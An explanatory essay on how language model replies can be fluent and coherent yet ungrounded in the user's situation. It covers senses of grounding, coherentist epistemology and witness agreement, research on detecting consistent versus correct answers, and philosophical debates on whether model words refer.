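# Apparent Understanding and Grounding in Language Model Outputs

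## What grounding and coherence mean

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text and used to answer questions, write documents and carry out tasks. Its answers are usually fluent and coherent, but a particular answer may have no connection to the circumstances of the person who asked. Philosophers, linguists and engineers call that connection "grounding", though they often mean different things by the term.

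An invented exchange shows the difficulty. A user writes, "My meeting has been moved. Should I still take the earlier train?" A model replies that the earlier train is the better choice because it leaves time for delays and preparation.

The reply does not contradict itself. An earlier train does leave more margin, people do like to prepare before meetings, and both points support the advice. A colleague might well say the same, but would probably know which meeting the user meant. The advice is good only if several things that neither party mentioned are true: "my meeting" and "the earlier train" each refer to one definite thing, the meeting is still in person and on the same day, and it now starts at a time for which the earlier train makes sense. The word "moved" leaves most of this open. The reply would read just as well but be wrong or useless if the meeting had moved from 10:00 to 15:00,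 since the user would arrive hours early, or to 8:30, since even the earlier train might get in too late, or to Thursday or a video call, since the user would not need a train today.

### How a model produces such a reply

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how developers first train a language model on text. The model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and encodes each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. From the tokens so far, it estimates the probability of each possible next token. Training compares this estimate with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to make that token more probable in that context. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

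OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. After training on a great deal of text, it predicts "right", "around" or "back". All three are plausible, which is why the output has an element of randomness and the same question can get different answers. If the sentence describes a real event, the woman turned one particular way, but the sentence doesn't contain enough information to determine which.

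After this stage, a model continues text but does not yet behave much like an assistant. Developers therefore train it further to give answers that people rate well. For the first version of ChatGPT, human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022). Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, which scores new replies by the preferences in those rankings. It then tuned the chatbot towards replies with high scores. OpenAI acknowledged that there was "no source of truth" during this stage of training, and that trainers tended to prefer longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It also said that the model would ideally ask about an ambiguous query, but that "our current models usually guess what the user intended".

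That was in 2022, and a note from OpenAI at the top of the post now says that ChatGPT has changed substantially. The general process remains similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training on text and other data, then further training meant to produce an assistant that behaves in line with the company's written constitution. Paid workers contribute in part by choosing between responses.

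A rater could see that the reply about the train is polite, gives reasons, and answers the question. The rater does not know when the meeting is either, so the rating cannot reward the model for getting that right. A careful rater might still prefer a reply that asks for the new time. Training on many such preferences would push the model towards asking when information is missing, but the ratings cannot supply that information.

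A trained model starts from the material it is given, called the context, and produces a reply one token at a time. In the invented exchange, the model has only the user's two sentences as context, plus whatever its parameters encode about trains, meetings and advice in general. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for the two Claude models, but a later cutoff would not help, because the training data would still not include a private meeting that somebody moved this morning.

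### What a deployed model may have besides text

Language models can draw on more than text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than ten trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video, the last two partly in the form of transcripts and captions. It calls the model a "text-output model with multimodal understanding capabilities", meaning that the model takes in images and other media and outputs text. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude outputs only text, but tests it on searching for information, reading charts and operating a computer.

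In a Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that many current systems combine one or more language models with retrieval (fetching relevant documents), external memory, tools and code execution, and sometimes with the ability to act in the physical world. For example, users can connect outside services to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Apps* (2025) says ChatGPT can then search the user's files and pull in data from them. OpenAI explains that if a Google account is connected, ChatGPT can read what it needs for a request from Gmail, Calendar or Drive, and its memory feature may use some of that information too.

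A model in 2026 could, in principle, look up the meeting. For this to work, the user must have connected the calendar, the system must consult it for this question, the search must find the right entry, the entry must be up to date, and the reply must use it. In this example, the user has connected nothing and has said nothing earlier in the conversation.

### Situation, coherence and apparent understanding

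The *situation* is the actual people, things, times and facts that a request is about, whether or not the text mentions them. For the user catching a train, it includes the meeting, its new start time, the place, the two trains and their timetable. Most of this is not in the two sentences.

*Coherence* is how well statements fit together. At a minimum, they must not contradict each other. A reply is more coherent when its parts also support each other, as the margin for delays supports the advice to leave early. A reader can judge coherence from the text alone, without checking a calendar.

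*Apparent understanding* is the impression, given by an output's form, that its producer has grasped the situation. The reply about the train gives that impression strongly because people who offer reasons that fit a question have usually understood it. This inference is less reliable for a language model. Rhee (2026) argues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that fluency alone does not settle whether a model's words mean or refer to anything. Whether the model has some inner understanding or consciousness is a further question, and the train example does not depend on the answer.

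*Grounding*, in its general sense, is a connection between an output and the situation it concerns that makes the output depend on the facts of that situation. The invented exchange lacks this dependence. The model receives the same two sentences whether the meeting moved to 11:00 or to 15:00, so it gives each possible reply the same probability in both cases. Two runs may still differ because generation involves randomness, but the difference will not depend on the meeting.

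An ungrounded reply can be right by luck. If the meeting moved from 10:00 to 9:30 and the earlier train arrives at 9:00, the advice was sound, but the user can't tell that from the reply.

### Narrower senses of grounding

Much of the confusion about "grounding" comes from its many meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses that the literature often mixes up, and engineers use a sixth.

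- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to the thing in the world that it stands for. The word "Paris" refers to the city of Paris, and arguably so does a map of it.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a word or concept to perception and movement. The concept "football" has it if it links to representations of kicking, of the sight of a pitch and of the sound of a ball. Rhee counts direct contact between a system's sensors and the world under this heading as well.
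- **Relational grounding** connects words to other words. Somebody who learns that bachelors are unmarried males has tied "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male", possibly without having met one.
- **Communicative grounding** is the work that people in a conversation do to establish that they have understood each other, as when a listener asks, "Which meeting, the one with the auditors?" This use comes from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan.
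- **Epistemic grounding** connects language to a store of information. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, searched a base of facts and rules about infectious blood diseases to suggest a diagnosis.
- **Grounding in sources** is the engineers' sense: the documents supplied with a request support what the reply states. If the calendar entry gives 9:30 and the reply gives 9:30, the reply is grounded in the entry.

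The last two are closely related. A language model can have epistemic grounding through an external database, and Coelho Mollo and Millière add that some researchers regard the model's parameters as a kind of knowledge base because they encode so many facts. A reply that draws only on the parameters may therefore have some epistemic grounding but no support in any document the user can check.

A reply can also be grounded in its source without being grounded in the general sense. Suppose the organiser moved the meeting again and nobody updated the calendar. A reply that repeats the calendar entry is fully supported by its source but wrong about the meeting.

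Different questions about models need different items from this list. Referential grounding concerns whether a model's word "train" is about trains at all. This question comes from what philosophers call the symbol grounding problem, which asks how a machine's symbols could have meaning apart from the people who interpret them. Sensorimotor and relational grounding are rival accounts of what a machine would need for that. Which train "the earlier train" refers to in a conversation is also a question of referential grounding, but the user and the model can often settle it only by communicating. Common ground between a person and a model is entirely a matter of communicative grounding. The value of retrieved documents depends on epistemic grounding and grounding in sources. Tools and observation also raise the general question of whether what the system consults matches the current situation.

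Grounding in the general sense means that an answer depends on how things are. This sense is the relevant one when a question contains false assumptions, leaves requirements unstated or lacks information, and it is also the one used in tests that try to distinguish grounding from coherence. A model might do well on grounding in one sense and badly in another, so a report that a system is "grounded" is of very little use unless it specifies the sense.

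### Three gaps in the train example

The reply about the train can lose touch with the situation at three kinds of place.

One is an *unstated premise*, something that must be true for the answer to hold but that nobody has said. The advice to take the earlier train depends on the meeting still being in person and on the same day. Both are reasonable defaults. Somebody who asks about a train probably has to travel, and a reader may well supply the same premises without noticing, which is partly why the advice seems sensible. By saying "still", the user also presupposes an existing plan to catch the earlier train. Linguists call it accommodation when a listener silently accepts such an assumption so that the conversation can go on.

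The new start time is *missing context*, meaning a fact that is relevant to the answer and that the user could supply but the model does not have. There is no default to use in its place, because general knowledge about meetings gives no reason to favour 11:00 over 15:00. The reply avoids the problem by leaving out the time, and it reads just as fluently without it.

The exchange also contains *unresolved reference*. An expression's referent is the particular thing it picks out on an occasion of use, and neither "my meeting" nor "the earlier train" has a settled referent here. The user may have three meetings that day. "Earlier" compares the train with another that nobody has named, so it might mean the earlier of two trains the user looked up last night, or the one before the user's usual train. The reply repeats the phrase "the earlier train", which makes it look as though both parties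 have the same train in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the related point that the same words may connect to the world differently for different human speakers, who therefore have to work together to be sure they mean the same thing.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the user adds that the meeting is now at 11:00, the model has the start time but still has no information about which train the user means or whether the meeting has become a video call. If the model can instead read the calendar and finds two meetings with changed times, it has plenty of context but still cannot determine which meeting the user is asking about.

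Filling a gap can be reasonable, because people leave gaps in nearly everything they say and asking about all of them would make conversation very tedious. Suppose the user's partner booked the tickets and heard about the new time over breakfast. A simple "yes" from the partner would be better grounded than the model's two good reasons, because the partner would have said "no" if the meeting had moved to the afternoon. A model without the partner's knowledge can turn the premise into a condition ("if you still have to be there in person"), ask for the new start time, and name the train it assumes the user means, all within a line or two.

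## Why a consistent answer can be out of touch with the facts

The reply about the earlier train is internally consistent, and it might seem even more trustworthy if the model gave it ten times in a row. Long before language models existed, philosophers asked how much trust such agreement deserves, both among a person's beliefs and among the reports of witnesses.

### The coherence theory and the isolation objection

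Most beliefs rest on other beliefs. A student who expects to pass tomorrow's exam may cite her earlier marks and her preparation, and someone can then ask why she trusts those. The reasons seem to go on forever, run in a circle, or stop at beliefs that need no further support. Foundationalists hold that they stop, often at experience. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), the philosopher Laurence BonJour argued that justification belongs to a person's whole system of beliefs rather than running in a line from one belief to the next. On his view, the system is justified by being coherent, and a single belief is justified by belonging to it.

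*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists BonJour's criteria for a coherent system of beliefs. The system must be free of contradictions. It gains coherence by avoiding clashes of probability (believing something while also believing it very unlikely) and by having many strong inferences between its beliefs. It loses coherence when it splits into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies. Modern coherentists claim that coherence justifies a belief, but they don't usually claim that it makes the belief true.

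Critics answer with the isolation objection:

1. Coherence is a relation that beliefs have to one another.
2. Beliefs can stand in that relation whatever the world outside them is like, as the sentences of a well-plotted novel do.
3. Justifying a belief about the world means giving some reason to think it true, which requires a link to how the world is.
4. Coherence alone therefore justifies no belief about the world.

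Critics add that any coherent system has rivals that are just as coherent but incompatible with it. In the train example, a model could tell the same user to take the later train because the meeting has moved and there is no sense in waiting for hours. That reply also gives reasons that fit its advice, but it contradicts the original reply.

BonJour tried to address this danger by building input from the world into his theory. Under his Observation Requirement, a justified system must contain "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which occur to a person without any inference, as when someone looks up and finds herself believing that it is raining. The system must also include the claim that such beliefs are likely to be true. BonJour also required the system to stay coherent over a fairly long period of continuous input (Golovko, 2024, *Metajustification, and necessity to reflect objective reality*).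 A made-up system would probably fail, because its owner would keep making observations that did not fit it.

This is a good reply. A story that stays consistent through years of unplanned observation is much better supported than one that somebody has merely made consistent. But BonJour gave up the position in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997). A system of beliefs can include the claim that it receives spontaneous observations, but so can indefinitely many rival systems, each describing a different world. To tell real input from described input, a person must be aware of their own beliefs as they occur, and a coherentist has no right to assume this awareness. *Coherentism Discomposed*, a critique of BonJour's book, argues that the Observation Requirement either fails to guarantee input from experience or guarantees it by giving up coherentism. BonJour still expected coherence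 to play a major part in the correct theory.

A language model can also appear to have received input when it hasn't. If the reply about the train began "I've checked your calendar", it would be more coherent, but only a record of an actual calendar request would show that the model had received anything.

### When agreement among witnesses counts

Even someone who accepts the isolation objection may think that agreement is some evidence of truth. In the classic example, which the philosopher C. I. Lewis gave in 1946, several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each report is weak evidence alone, but together they make the story very probable, because the witnesses could have told many different false stories and were unlikely to all pick the same one by chance.

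Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5, and a witness affirms it with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. One affirmation raises the claim's probability to 0.70. Each independent affirmation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.3, so five raise them to (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. Five affirmations are much weaker evidence if the witnesses are not independent, or if the truth has no influence on what they say.

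| Five agreeing reports | Chance of this agreement if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent witnesses | 0.168 | 0.0024 | 0.986 |
| One witness and four who copy | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Witnesses who affirm regardless | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Lewis held that each witness needs some credibility to begin with. BonJour thought independence was enough, but Olsson later proved Lewis right under the standard definition of independence. If a single report doesn't change the probability of a claim, the witness must be equally likely to make that report whether the claim is true or false. Each such report multiplies the odds of the claim by 1, so any number of independent reports leaves the odds unchanged. Coherence can therefore increase credibility that reports already have, but can't create it. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence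 and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, replies for the coherentists that such proofs may not apply to theories that measure coherence by explanation instead of probability. Paul Thagard's, the best-known theory of that kind, gives reports of observation some acceptability of their own, so it doesn't rely on coherence alone either.

Even a small doubt about whether witnesses are independent can make their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the witnesses conferred, so that the others repeat whatever the first one says. The probability that five agreeing reports are right then falls from 0.986 to 0.87. With twenty agreeing reports, it falls further, to 0.70. Twenty independent witnesses who each err 30% of the time would almost certainly disagree somewhere, so perfect agreement among twenty is mostly evidence that they conferred.

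Lewis's point about the number of false stories also depends on how errors arise. Suppose a question has a hundred possible answers and two witnesses are each right 30% of the time. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the 99 wrong answers, an answer they agree on has a 95% chance of being right. If everyone who is wrong repeats the same popular myth, that chance falls to 16%, which is lower than the 30% for one witness alone.

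One might still hope that, with independent and fairly reliable sources, a more coherent set of reports is always more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, showed that it isn't. Three witnesses each report a different proposition. Let a₀ be the prior probability that all three propositions are true, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on up to a₃. Let x be the chance that a witness makes a report if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true (0.3/0.7, or 0.43, for the witnesses above). Once the reports are in, the probability that all three are true is

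a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

Bovens and Hartmann compared one set of propositions with the values 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.55 with another that has 0.05, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.05. With reliable witnesses (x = 0.1), the probabilities that the sets are true are 0.61 and 0.65. With weaker witnesses (x = 0.5), they are 0.17 and 0.15, so the order reverses. Whichever set one calls more coherent is therefore less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability. Olsson proved a similar theorem for witnesses whose reliability is itself uncertain. These results rule out a general law that more coherent sets are more likely to be true, but they don't rule out a tendency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures of coherence, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases.

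### Which witnesses repeated samples resemble

The witness calculation needs only the chance that a source gives an answer when that answer is true and the chance that it gives the same answer when it is false. The calculation can therefore be applied to a language model without assuming that the model has beliefs, which philosophers disagree about. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others, depending partly on whether training aimed at truthfulness.

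Five samples from one model with the same prompt share the same parameters and context, and differ only in the random choice of tokens. Further sampling shows more precisely how the model tends to answer, but not whether that tendency fits the facts. If a model gives the same wrong date for a treaty 95% of the time, a thousand samples will show accurately how often it gives that date, but not that the date is wrong. Bovens and Hartmann make the general point that sources acting in unison are indistinguishable from a single source.

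For a question of general knowledge, agreeing samples are more like one witness's statement and four copies of it than the statements of five independent witnesses. Answers from different models are probably somewhat more independent, though models that learned from much the same text can share its mistakes. The train reply is worse evidence because it does not depend on the meeting at all. The model is like a witness who says yes whatever happened, so ten matching replies leave the probability unchanged.

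Sampling still has a use. A single answer does not reveal whether the model would have given a different one a moment later, and a model that is guessing tends to waver. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that turns this wavering into a warning sign. They were after confabulations, which are false answers that sound plausible but are more or less random. Their measure, *semantic entropy*, takes several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

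H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that an answer has meaning c, which one can estimate from the share of samples in that group.

Suppose a model is asked ten times what year a bridge opened, and five answers mean 1931, three mean 1934 and two mean 1937. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03, which is high enough to cast doubt on the answer. If all ten mean 1934, the entropy is 0, even if every sentence is worded differently. This is why grouping by meaning helps, since paraphrasing alone would raise a measure based on wording. But the entropy would still be 0 if the bridge had actually opened in 1931, because the formula has no term for the actual year. An error that the model repeats every time therefore gets the same score as a well-known fact.

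### Consistency across prompts

Repeating a prompt word for word is a mild test, and rewording it is harsher. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, did this on a large scale. They say a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) shows *prompt multiplicity* for a model if the model's answer to at least one question changes between equivalent versions of the prompt. They measure it in two ways:

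- *Ambiguity* is the share of questions in the benchmark for which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers.
- *Self-consistency* belongs to a single question. It is the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same answer.

A question counts as "prompt-agnostic" if its self-consistency is at least 0.8 and as "prompt-sensitive" otherwise. With ten versions, at least nine answers must match to reach that threshold. Ganesh and colleagues class every prompt-sensitive answer as randomness, even if it is correct. They reasonably argue that a slightly different prompt would have produced a different answer.

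Researchers tested 16 models from six families on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, they shuffled the answer options, shuffled the worked examples in the prompt, or had another model paraphrase the text. Average accuracy hardly changed, which is why earlier researchers had seen little to worry about, but individual answers changed often. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35% under every arrangement but changed its answer on 61% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy and changed its answer on 31%.

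One question concerned a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. The base Llama3-8B model picked different drugs when the order of the options changed. The Instruct version always picked tetracycline, a wrong answer and a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who asked twice might catch the base model's mistake, but the Instruct version's repeated answer would reassure them.

The type of error also varied with the subject. Errors on Med-HALT were largely random, while most errors on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions, stayed the same across prompts. This is because the training text contains the same mistake many times.

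Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether the scores from four common hallucination detection methods, all based on a model's uncertainty, separate correct answers from incorrect ones or consistent answers from inconsistent ones. They concluded that the methods detect "consistency, not correctness", but their results support a weaker claim. Across three benchmarks, the scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 tests, and between correct and incorrect answers in 6 of 12. The methods therefore do detect something about correctness, depending on the benchmark. Three of the four separated correct from incorrect answers on Med-HALT, but none did on TruthfulQA, where errors are stable.

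The study tested models from 2024 or earlier on multiple-choice questions, which are not how most people use a chatbot, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The reason for the failure on TruthfulQA is less likely to become outdated, because a score based on a model's own uncertainty cannot flag a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

### Errors that a model repeats

In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) distinguish "transient" hallucinations, which vary from sample to sample, from "stubborn" ones, which a model repeats with high confidence. They argue that semantic entropy and similar measures must fail on stubborn errors because these measures rely on disagreement among samples.

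Liew and colleagues instead examine the inside of the model. They suppose that a fact that appeared in many training contexts has broad support in the model's parameters, while a stubborn error comes from memorising a few noisy examples and has narrow support. To test for this, they add random noise to the vectors that encode the question and compare the gradients (the directions in which training would adjust the parameters) with and without the noise. A large change suggests brittle memorisation. They report that this method beats entropy-based methods on several benchmarks. However, it requires access to the model's parameters, and it measures how the model stored a claim, so a true fact that appeared once in the training text would probably look brittle, and a myth that appeared ten thousand times would probably look solid.

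Persistent errors can also occur when the model has the right information. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that had to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with Warner Bros. Records but *not* with the act All-Stars. The correct answer was Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model picked Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that "Warner Bros. Records" has a stronger link to Clapton in the training text, and that this link outweighs the word "not".

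Researchers tested the idea by inventing 50 pairs of people and further training three models on facts about them, varying how often each fact appeared. The more often a fact appeared with one person in training, the more the model favoured that person when the fact came up later. In the model with the largest effect, the measured preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564. A confident answer can therefore reflect how often an association appeared in text instead of the conditions in the question.

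Tong and colleagues also built a detector that deletes the keyword with the most influence on the answer and checks the model's new answer. If the original answer was wrong, the correct one often emerges, whereas if it was right, mostly no clear answer emerges. On questions where the model demonstrably had the knowledge, the detector ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one about 91% of the time. For other errors, they recommend uncertainty measures when answers are unstable and checking against outside evidence when the model's knowledge is wrong.

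### Incoherence as a sign of error

Coherence is still useful, and the best recent evidence for this comes from *Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026), which tested whether the probabilities that models state obey the law of total probability. Suppose a news source may be careful or careless. The probability that its report is true should equal the probability that the source is careful times the probability that the report is true if so, plus the same product for a careless source. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 that the source is careful, 0.9 that the report is true if it is, and 0.5 if it isn't, then its overall probability that the report is true should be 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. If the model answers 0.60 when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent.

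Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. The gap between the direct answer and the calculated one is the residual, which Potash measured in log-odds (near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points). Of the seven models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with average residuals of 0.08 and 0.12, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, at 0.37.

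Potash could calculate the right answer to every question, so the study could also compare incoherence with error. In every model, larger residuals tended to go with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with residuals above 0.5 had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as direct answers with residuals of at most 0.1, although the two most coherent models produced only two and four answers with residuals above 0.5. A large residual is a practical warning sign because anybody can calculate it without knowing the right answer.

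Part of the relationship is automatic, as Potash points out, because if two estimates of the same quantity are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the truth. Even the coherent answers had an average error between 0.21 and 0.41, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale. In the example above, a direct answer of 0.74 would be perfectly coherent, but if the source's record justified a probability of only 0.2 that it was careful, the right answer would be 0.58. Potash's questions came with records from which the model could work out the answer. The user's two sentences about the train contain no such record, so a low residual there would be much less encouraging.

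### Understanding as resistance to losing bets

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, September 2026) goes further and proposes defining understanding by coherence. It treats the probability that a model gives a claim as the price at which the model will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. If a model gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, a trader can sell it both tickets for 1.2 and pay out exactly 1, gaining 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Under this definition, a model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no trader who combines bets on at most k logically related claims can guarantee a profit above ε. The model must also give a claim the same price however the question is phrased.

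Dragonevskiy proves that ordinary training on text can violate this even when it works perfectly. For example, suppose two authors write equal amounts of a body of text. One always asserts a claim, the other always denies it, and they tend to write in different styles. The strength of the link between author and style, ρ, is 0.2.

1. The author who asserts the claim uses style A with probability (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 and style B with probability 0.4. For the author who denies it, the figures are the other way round.
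2. Given a passage in style A, the probability that the asserting author wrote it is therefore 0.6. In style B it is 0.4.
3. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.6 when the question is in style A and 0.4 when it is in style B.
4. A trader buys a ticket from the model at 0.4 and sells it one at 0.6. If the claim is true, the two payouts of 1 cancel. If it is false, neither ticket pays. The trader keeps 0.2 either way.

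(That is the profit on one whole ticket each way. The definition limits total stakes, so the trader can take half of each and earn 0.1.) The model has made no mistake about the text, since style is evidence of who is writing, but a user's choice of style is not evidence about the claim. More text of the same kind would not help, because the training never compares the two prices.

The theorem also shows that coherence would achieve little here. A model that answered 0.5 in both styles would be safe from the trader, and so would one that answered 0.9 in both, whether or not the claim was true. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that a coherent flat-earther loses no logical bets, that a model answering 0.5 to everything is coherent too, and that the definition covers inference but not reference to the world. "Understanding" in the paper's title is therefore a generous word for what the definition measures.

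The experiments, on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, showed the same limits. Within a single question format, the median guaranteed profit was close to zero, but the larger Qwen models were also almost fully confident in nearly every answer, right or wrong. When Dragonevskiy trained a small model to avoid losing bets, some runs became coherent by drifting towards 0.5 for every claim or towards extreme values unrelated to the truth. Adding a penalty for wrong probabilities on claims with known answers mostly prevented this, and accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for ordinary training. The known answers tied the model's probabilities to the facts, and the betting made its other answers consistent with them.

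### How uneven the evidence is

These results suggest that incoherence counts against an answer more than coherence counts in its favour. For outright contradictions, this follows from logic, because at least one of two contradictory statements must be false, whereas agreement doesn't guarantee that either statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that signs of incoherence are often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs, whatever one thinks of coherence as a guide to truth.

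Whether consistency or inconsistency across samples or prompts is the stronger signal of correctness depends on the model. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and is consistent on 90% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. A consistent answer is then right with probability 0.81, and an inconsistent one with probability 0.32. Relative to the 70% baseline, inconsistency changes the estimate by 38 points and consistency by 11. Now suppose a model with the same accuracy is consistent on 40% of the questions it gets right but only 5% of those it gets wrong. Its consistent answers are right with probability 0.95 and its inconsistent ones with probability 0.60, so consistency is the stronger signal. The usual pattern, in which inconsistency is the stronger signal, therefore holds for models that are consistent whether right or wrong, and as models become more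 consistent, a repeated answer gives a user less evidence that it is correct.

Even a clear contradiction does not show which answer to drop. In Potash's study, when Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted itself, its direct answer was usually further from the truth than its calculated one, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the calculated answer had the larger error on average. Dragonevskiy tried repairing contradictions by moving a model's probabilities to the nearest coherent values, without further training. Reconciling claims with their negations raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, but forcing paraphrases of the same claim to agree lowered it from 50% to 47%.

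## Whether a language model's words refer to anything

A model could state coherent probabilities about Paris without its word "Paris" referring to the city. In its training text, "Paris" is a token that often occurs near "France" and "Seine". Whether such a word also connects to anything outside the text is a question about referential grounding. Philosophers asked this question about computers long before language models existed.

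### The symbol grounding problem

In the 1980s, many cognitive scientists thought of the mind as a system that manipulates symbols. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad described such a system as a set of arbitrary tokens and rules for combining them based only on their shapes. People can interpret the tokens as standing for things. A payroll program, for instance, adds and compares strings of digits that its users read as wages. Harnad asked how the symbols' meaning could belong to the system itself instead of depending on the people who interpret them.

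Harnad illustrated the difficulty with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more words and their definitions, never to the things the words refer to. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it with enormous effort, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and their experience of the world. He thought it impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone, and he compared a pure symbol system to that learner.

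Harnad traced the symbol grounding problem to John Searle's Chinese room argument (1980). Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined following rules that match incoming Chinese characters to outgoing ones purely by shape. With good enough rules, the replies would look like those of a Chinese speaker, but Searle would not understand them. A computer running the same rules does nothing more, so Searle concluded that it would not understand Chinese either. Reference is narrower than understanding, and many philosophers who now argue that language models' words refer to things do not claim that the models understand anything.

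In Harnad's own solution, a system first forms internal copies of the shapes that objects cast on its sensors, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns which features separate horses from everything else and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has them. Once it has connected "horse" and "stripes" to what it senses, the system can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and could recognise the first zebra it sees. On this account, people can learn most of their words from other words, as long as they have learned some through their senses.

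### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in 2020 with a thought experiment, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and starts answering both people. Its messages about coconuts make sense to them, although it has only observed the signals and has never encountered a coconut.

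Applied to reference, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model trained on text receives only form, meaning signals and the patterns among them.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. (Bender and Koller had in mind mainly what a speaker intends to communicate.)
3. No system can learn that relation from form alone.
4. A system's words refer to things only if the system has learned what the words relate to.
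5. The model's words therefore refer to nothing, and readers supply whatever meaning they find.

Bender and Koller themselves concluded that such a model cannot *learn* meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, note that whether the model's words refer is a different question, so the argument needs the fourth premise to reach a conclusion about reference.

Mandelkern and Linzen reject that premise because people often refer to things they know almost nothing about. They also object to the phrase "only form", since the words in a text have a history of use. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that form is cut off from the world in the way the third premise requires, and add that some training goes beyond form by rewarding factual accuracy. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), dispute that meaning must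 involve something outside language. Rhee agrees that text does not give a model human understanding but denies that this rules out reference.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would give itself away if somebody asked a practical question about unfamiliar objects, such as how to build a coconut catapult. That prediction now looks wrong, because language models often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière assume in their version that the castaways might never notice. The argument doesn't depend on the prediction, though, because even a flawless imitation would leave open whether the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts.

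### Reference through a history of use

In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued for externalism, which holds that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. They rejected the once popular view that a name refers to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs about it.

Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate reference with a student called Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke reads in a single sentence that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, and he repeats the claim in a text message. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. Luke's message is false because Peano did not prove it, so Luke has referred to Peano even though his only substantial belief about the man is wrong. If Luke's word "Peano" referred to whoever fits his belief, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. Ants that happened to trace the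 same sentence in the sand would not have referred to anyone.

The difference lies in the history of the word. In Kripke's simplified picture, somebody names a thing, and other people then learn the name from one another in a chain that reaches the present speaker. Luke joined such a chain by reading the sentence.

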